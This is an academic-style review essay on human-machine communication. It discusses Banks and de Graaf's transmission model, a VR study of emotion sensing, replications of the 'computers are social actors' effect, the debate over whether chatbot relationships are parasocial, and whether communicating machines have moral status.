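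But bits do not measure importance, as Weaver showed with his example of the Bible and the word "Yes". Maya's decision not to attend on Thursday is a choice between two options, so it amounts to at most one bit, but it matters more to Tom than the choice of slot. A researcher would therefore have to list who chose what and judge which choices matter for the research question. This goes beyond the three criteria, though it follows Banks and de Graaf's advice to look at what each agent does.

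### Expressing emotion without sensing it

An agent may also be good at one role and bad at another. Argasiński (2026), in *The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It*, tested an assumption behind systems that try to adapt to their users' emotions. Such a system infers a person's emotional state from bodily signals, stages an event to change that state, and measures the signals again to detect the response. This works only if the person feels the intended emotion and the signals reveal it.

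Twenty adults wearing virtual-reality headsets sorted the casualties of a bus crash by urgency. During the task, the system presented six scripted events in random order: an aggressive bystander, an explosion, a panicking victim, bystanders filming on their phones, a miscarriage and a scream. The events came from 919 incidents that 104 paramedics and firefighters had described. Participants rated their feelings at the start and after each event, while inexpensive sensors recorded heart activity and skin conductance, which rises with sweating.

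Argasiński found that the events had large emotional effects. The average rating of pleasantness fell by between 1.11 and 1.72 times the standard deviation of the changes. The aggressive bystander mainly caused anger, the explosion fear, and the miscarriage sadness and guilt. A simple classifier given only a participant's emotion ratings identified the right event 35% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance.

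The signals that such a system would read showed a different pattern. Participants' ratings of how aroused they felt hardly changed, with no effect above 0.28. Skin conductance rose clearly for the explosion (1.23) and the panicking victim (0.76), but the effect for the miscarriage was only 0.18, although that event caused the largest fall in pleasantness. Argasiński concludes that the body responded more to how sudden or striking an event was than to what it meant.

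In the transmission model's terms, the system was an effective sender of emotional messages but would probably be a poor receiver of emotional replies through these sensors. Agency and influence do not capture this difference, because the system had plenty of both. Its events were fixed in advance, whatever the participants did, so it sent messages without being interactive. People had written the events, so one could call the system a channel for its designers, as one could call the AI agent a channel when Maya dictates. Argasiński treats the system as the immediate source of the messages and does not claim that it composed them.

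The title overstates the result somewhat. The experiment did not include a system that read the signals and responded to them, so it tested only the signals such a system would use. With 20 participants, it could rule out large changes in felt arousal but not small ones, and a brief spike might have passed before people gave their ratings. The finding also covers only heart and skin sensors. Argasiński suggests that designers use short questions, behaviour and language instead, and a chatbot that asks people how they feel already has access to some of these.

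Even the sensors registered the explosion, so they received something. By Banks and de Graaf's definition, a program that turned their readings into a stress score would be a receiver that makes meaning, but it would probably not detect the participants' grief at the miscarriage. Whether the program counts as a receiver therefore depends on which message the researcher has in mind.

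## Reception and the question of AI systems as social actors

Researchers who cite Banks and de Graaf mostly take up the general idea that machines can communicate but don't use the transmission model. No one seems to have tested the model by name or set out to refute it. The most direct later use is Banks's own *Ghosting the Machine* (2026), which draws on the model to argue that people's relations with chatbots both feel social and are social.

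### How other researchers have used the paper

Gibbs, Kirkwood and colleagues (2021), in *Negotiating Agency and Control*, cite the 2020 paper for the view that technology can be an agent rather than a tool, and for its call to treat human and machine roles more equally. They then turn to the sociologist Anthony Giddens to explain how people and machines negotiate control in organisations.

Giddens's structuration theory holds that people create rules and resources, which in turn enable and limit what people do. In this theory, an agent knows about its circumstances and monitors its own actions and their results. Gibbs and colleagues extend both requirements to machines. Uber's software, for example, has data on drivers' locations, ratings and willingness to accept jobs, and uses it to direct the drivers. Subordinates also have some control, since they can use whatever resources they have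 to influence those above them. Truck drivers, for instance, have found ways around the electronic systems that monitor them.

The transmission model could describe the messages between Uber's software and a driver, but it would not show that the software manages the driver rather than the reverse. That may be why Gibbs and colleagues take a premise from Banks and de Graaf's paper but their theory from Giddens. Giddens also sets a higher standard for agents. A speed bump makes a difference to drivers but would not meet that standard, because it has no knowledge of them.

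Dogruel and Dickel (2022), in *Die Kommunikativierung der Maschinen*, mention the paper only in passing, among works that emphasise the growing agency of machines. They doubt that the question "Can machines communicate?" has a clear answer, so they ask under what conditions people *attribute* communication to machines. They identify three forces that make this more likely:

- Humans lose control over the exchange.
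- Machines get better at simulating the way humans convey meaning.
- Films, news coverage and advertisements portray machines as communicators, as when Amazon's commercials show its assistant Alexa "listening" and "understanding".

People who text their friends are already used to accepting words on a screen as coming from somebody, so a chatbot does not need a body to be accepted as a social actor.

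The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. A machine that plays a recorded telephone announcement controls everything the caller hears, but Dogruel and Dickel think callers are very unlikely to regard it as an agent, because it can hardly respond to them. For Banks and de Graaf, it could still be a sender or a channel, whatever callers think of it. A company should study attribution to learn why callers hang up, and function to learn where a message went wrong.

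Newer work on AI tends to start from other theories. Guglielmo, O'Loughlin and Snowball (2026), in *What Is at Stake?*, extend the cultural theorist Stuart Hall's account of encoding and decoding to generative AI. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) comes closer to the agent-agnostic question because it follows an AI agent through several communicative roles in one workflow. For example, when the agent drafts a pitch that a communications manager sends to a journalist, the agent is a co-author and the manager remains the apparent source. But the paper takes its roles from a typology by Sundar and Lee and focuses on how users may perceive the agent as a source.

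### Computers as social actors

The study of such perceptions goes back to the early 1990s, when Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues began the research known as "computers are social actors". They claimed that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers aren't people. A social actor here is something that people treat as taking part in social exchange. According to *Talking body*, people in these studies rated a computer more positively when it was labelled a teammate, and preferred computers that flattered them.

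Reeves and Nass explained the effect by evolution. For most of human history, only living beings, mostly humans, gave off rich social cues, so the brain evolved to respond to such cues quickly and without reflection. If that is right, neither experience with computers nor the passing of 30 years should change the effect.

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) tested this by repeating a famous 1994 experiment. The experiment relies on people's politeness, since they judge an interviewer more kindly when the interviewer asks for the evaluation than when somebody else does. A desktop computer presented each participant with 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test, and then praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer's performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room.

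| | Participants | Average rating, same computer | Average rating, different computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study (1994) | 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Replication (2022) | 132 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

In 1994, people were more polite to the computer's "face". The 2022 replication found no significant difference (*p* = 0.852, with an effect of −0.03 standard deviations). It could have missed a small effect, of up to about a third of a standard deviation, but is unlikely to have missed one as large as the original.

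Heyselaar concludes that the effect is short-lived and may apply only to new technology. In 1994, a computer that talked about itself was a novelty. The result fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one: the 1994 study, with ten people in each group, overestimated the effect or found one by chance. A third possibility, which Heyselaar raises, is that participants in 2022 assumed the two computers were connected and were polite to both. The scores are compatible with this, since both groups in 2022 gave ratings close to those of the polite group in 1994. Heyselaar's study tested only politeness, so it does not refute the rest of the research.

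Whatever the explanation, the experiments measured how people behaved. In both 1994 and 2022, the computer followed a fixed script, giving everyone the same facts in the same order and telling them they had answered the same eight questions correctly. Argasiński notes that in the classic experiments generally, researchers wrote the machine's behaviour in advance. In the transmission model's terms, the computer delivered praise and took in ratings in both years. If people's politeness had made it a communicator in 1994, it would have stopped being one by 2022 without any change in what it did. The findings bear on Banks and de Graaf's criterion of influence, but they cannot show whether the machine composed a message or understood a reply.

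People may also expect a machine to understand something it lacks the information to understand. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, showed 327 students scenes in which someone talks to ChatGPT by voice. In one, a chatbot tells Hannah that the cafeteria will be open for another half an hour. She finds the doors locked and says, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." Her recorded tone is neutral, and the chatbot has no information about the locked doors. Participants who knew about them nevertheless tended to expect the chatbot to detect the sarcasm and reply accordingly. People show the same bias when judging other people, so this is a social response of a kind, but it is not evidence that the chatbot can detect sarcasm.

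*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* found that people generally perceive artificial agents as having fewer social attributes than human partners, although the size of the gap varied greatly between studies. The gaps in likeability and competence disappeared when the agent and the human looked alike. In *Disentangling two fundamental paradigms in human-machine communication research*, van der Goot and Etzrodt (2023) distinguish research on people who respond to machines as if they were human from research on machines that prompt people to reflect on what humans and machines are.

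A person can start and stop treating a machine as a social actor within half a minute. Muhle (2024), in *Robots as addressable non-persons*, analysed a museum visitor's meeting with Nadine, a robot that closely resembles its developer. Nadine raised its head and waved, and the man smiled, nodded and walked towards it. Then the robot froze. The man stopped smiling, read the sign on the desk and examined the robot as an exhibit, then told his companion that he did not know what to ask it. Muhle describes Nadine as an "addressable non-person", something one can talk to without regarding it as a person.

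### The dispute over "parasocial" relations

Banks uses "social" in a different sense, for what the machine does. The paper is a preprint of April 2026 about conversational agents, which include voice assistants, AI companions and some social robots. Its argument rests on three definitions:

- **Functional agency** is the capacity to act and to affect the world, whether or not humans perceive it.
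- **Social agency** is one part of functional agency, the capacity to engage other agents in "coordinated meaning-making through message exchanges and interpretation".
- **Reciprocity** consists of "conditional exchanges that are mutually contingent", so that what each party does depends on what the other has done.

Banks cites the 2020 model and Guzman's work for the claim that these agents can generate information, encode and send messages, and receive and decode them. When they exchange messages with people, they exercise social agency and are therefore "functionally social". The 2020 paper is theoretical, so it supplies the vocabulary for this claim rather than evidence. Anyone who accepts the vocabulary needs little further evidence to apply the claim to a chatbot that composes its own replies.

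Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term "parasocial" in 1956 to describe the intimacy that audiences feel with performers on screen. Horton and Wohl called this intimacy "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer". People have since applied the term to AI as well. Cambridge Dictionary made it the word of the year for 2025, and its definition includes artificial intelligence along with celebrities and fictional characters.

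Banks objects to calling relationships with chatbots parasocial, because chatbots respond to their users. Shouting a warning at a television detective does not change the script, but telling an AI companion about a bad day changes its next message. Both parties shape the conversation, many agents adapt to their users over time, and users often put in effort too. Banks argues that researchers who overlook this will choose the wrong variables and neglect matters such as how trust is repaired after a quarrel. The label also suggests that the relationship is unreal, which can stigmatise the people in it.

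Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024) make the opposing case in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*. They accept that a chat has the outward form of a conversation, with turns, follow-up questions and corrections. But they argue that a chatbot has no communicative intent and no grasp of the shared situation, so the exchange is "two lines of unidirectional communication", one of them a series of statistical functions. Users supply the missing context and project a personality onto the output. On this view, reciprocity is an illusion, and it is risky because a user who feels close to a chatbot may trust its errors or disclose sensitive information.

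Maeda and Quan-Haase's claim that language models cannot simulate or reconstruct the context of a conversation is outdated, since current systems routinely keep track of long exchanges and act on them. The claim about intent does not depend on the claim about context, because a system could handle context very well and still mean nothing by what it produces.

Banks replies to three likely objections. The first is that the relationship is asymmetric, since a chatbot cannot decline to take part. Banks answers that children and parents also have unequal relationships and often cannot leave them. This is correct but does not answer Maeda and Quan-Haase, who already grant that genuine relationships are "reciprocal if not always equal". They care about why the chatbot responds, and they take its continued kindness to a user who insults it as a sign that it invests nothing in the user. Banks uses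 much the same fact to support the opposite view, observing that many agents "can't not reciprocate".

Banks responds to the objection that the relationship rests on a fiction by saying that users usually know they are talking to a machine and take this into account. But television viewers also know that the detective is an actor, so this knowledge does not distinguish the two cases. Banks adds that nobody can fully know another mind. This is a reason to avoid both confidently denying that a chatbot has an inner life and assuming that it has one.

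The last objection is that people merely project feelings onto the machine. Banks replies that people also project feelings onto dogs, and that if projection were enough to make a relationship parasocial, nearly every relationship would be. This shows that projection alone is a poor test. But most people believe that a dog has feelings of its own, even if its owner misreads them, so the comparison cannot show that a relationship would be social if one party felt nothing.

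Much depends on the definition of reciprocity. Banks admits in a footnote that the definition is "minimalist" compared with those that involve understanding and obligation, but defends it because it avoids assumptions about inner states and allows comparison between different kinds of being. It is also very broad. Suppose a customer presses a button on a vending machine, the display shows that the crisps have sold out, and the customer chooses chocolate. Each step depends on the one before, so the customer and the machine reciprocate under this definition. Adding a requirement for meaning-making would hardly exclude the machine, because the 2020 paper defines meaning-making broadly too. Banks also defines conversational agents partly by their capacity to "afford sustained social relations", which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

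Maeda and Quan-Haase start from premises that settle the question the other way. If genuine reciprocity requires communicative intent, and statistical models cannot have such intent, then no chatbot can reciprocate, however well it responds. They also say openly that they are expanding the concept of parasociality to cover AI, so their broader use of the word is a deliberate proposal.

The narrower part of Banks's argument does not depend on the minimal definition. By Horton and Wohl's criteria, a relationship with a responsive chatbot is not one-sided in the way a viewer's relationship with a television character is. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, use the parasocial framework but concede that AI agents can "talk back". Researchers therefore have good reason to stop applying measures designed for television audiences to chatbot users without checking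 that the measures fit.

But a relationship can be neither parasocial nor fully social. In KU News' *Study prompts new theory of human-machine communication*, Piercy, who directs a human-machine communication laboratory at the University of Kansas, argues that social exchange theory does not truly apply to machines because they do not judge their users. That theory explains relationships by what people give and receive. Piercy and colleagues propose a separate theory of "socio-technical exchange". In their 2022 study, people often preferred to ask a machine simple or embarrassing questions, perhaps partly because it would not judge them. A researcher who classified the machine as just another social partner could miss this part of its appeal.

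The word "parasocial" remains in use. Borges and Gill (2026) wrote of the "parasocial dynamics" of AI agents in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* in August, four months after the preprint.

### Communicator, social actor and moral status

The debate about AI systems as social actors involves three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a machine functions as a communicator, which researchers can check by examining what it does with messages. The second is that people treat it as a social actor, which researchers can check by observing people. The third is that it has moral status, meaning that others owe it moral consideration for its own sake.

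*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that exchanges between machines are meaningful as long as they belong to a larger system that includes human interpretation and accountability, and that humans remain responsible even when a machine carries out the task. The point about responsibility is easily confused with the question of whether a machine can be a sender, but it is compatible with calling the machine one. If Maya's AI agent writes Tom a rude email, the agent may have selected the words, but Maya or the company that built the agent has to answer for them.

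Banks and de Graaf do not claim that machines have moral status. They note that researchers have begun to debate whether people perceive machines as worthy of moral care, "regardless of whether that is technically feasible or even desirable", and present the debate as a sign of machines' influence on people. Their conclusion treats "moral consequences" as potentially equivalent for humans and machines, which is harder to interpret. It could mean that a false message may do as much harm coming from a machine as from a person, which is plausible and does not require the machine to have moral status. It could also mean that a machine can be wronged in an exchange as a person can, but the paper offers no argument for that.

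Functioning as a communicator does not establish moral status. A mail server communicates when it returns an error message, but nobody owes it kindness. Communication is not necessary for moral status either, since a patient under anaesthetic sends no messages and still has it. Banks describes social exchange between humans and machines as "independent of either agent's inner states". If moral status depends on inner states, such as the capacity to suffer, evidence that leaves them out cannot establish it.

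Being treated as a social actor does not establish that a system has a claim to moral consideration. If it did, desktop computers would have had some claim in 1994, when students were polite to them, and would have lost it by 2022 because students had stopped being polite.

A defender of a relational view would disagree with this. Philosophers such as David Gunkel hold that moral consideration depends more on how people relate to an entity than on its internal properties. They could add that years with an AI companion might be the kind of relationship they have in mind, but a moment's politeness in a laboratory is not. On such a view, the way people treat a machine would count towards its moral status. But that conclusion depends on the relational view itself, which is contested in ethics and which no experiment on social responses can confirm.

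None of this shows that AI systems lack moral status. A system's communication might provide some evidence about its inner states, though a system trained on human writing could describe feelings without having any. Some moral questions about these relationships don't depend on whether AI systems have moral status. For example, a user who grieves when a company shuts down an AI companion may have a fair complaint based on the user's own moral status.
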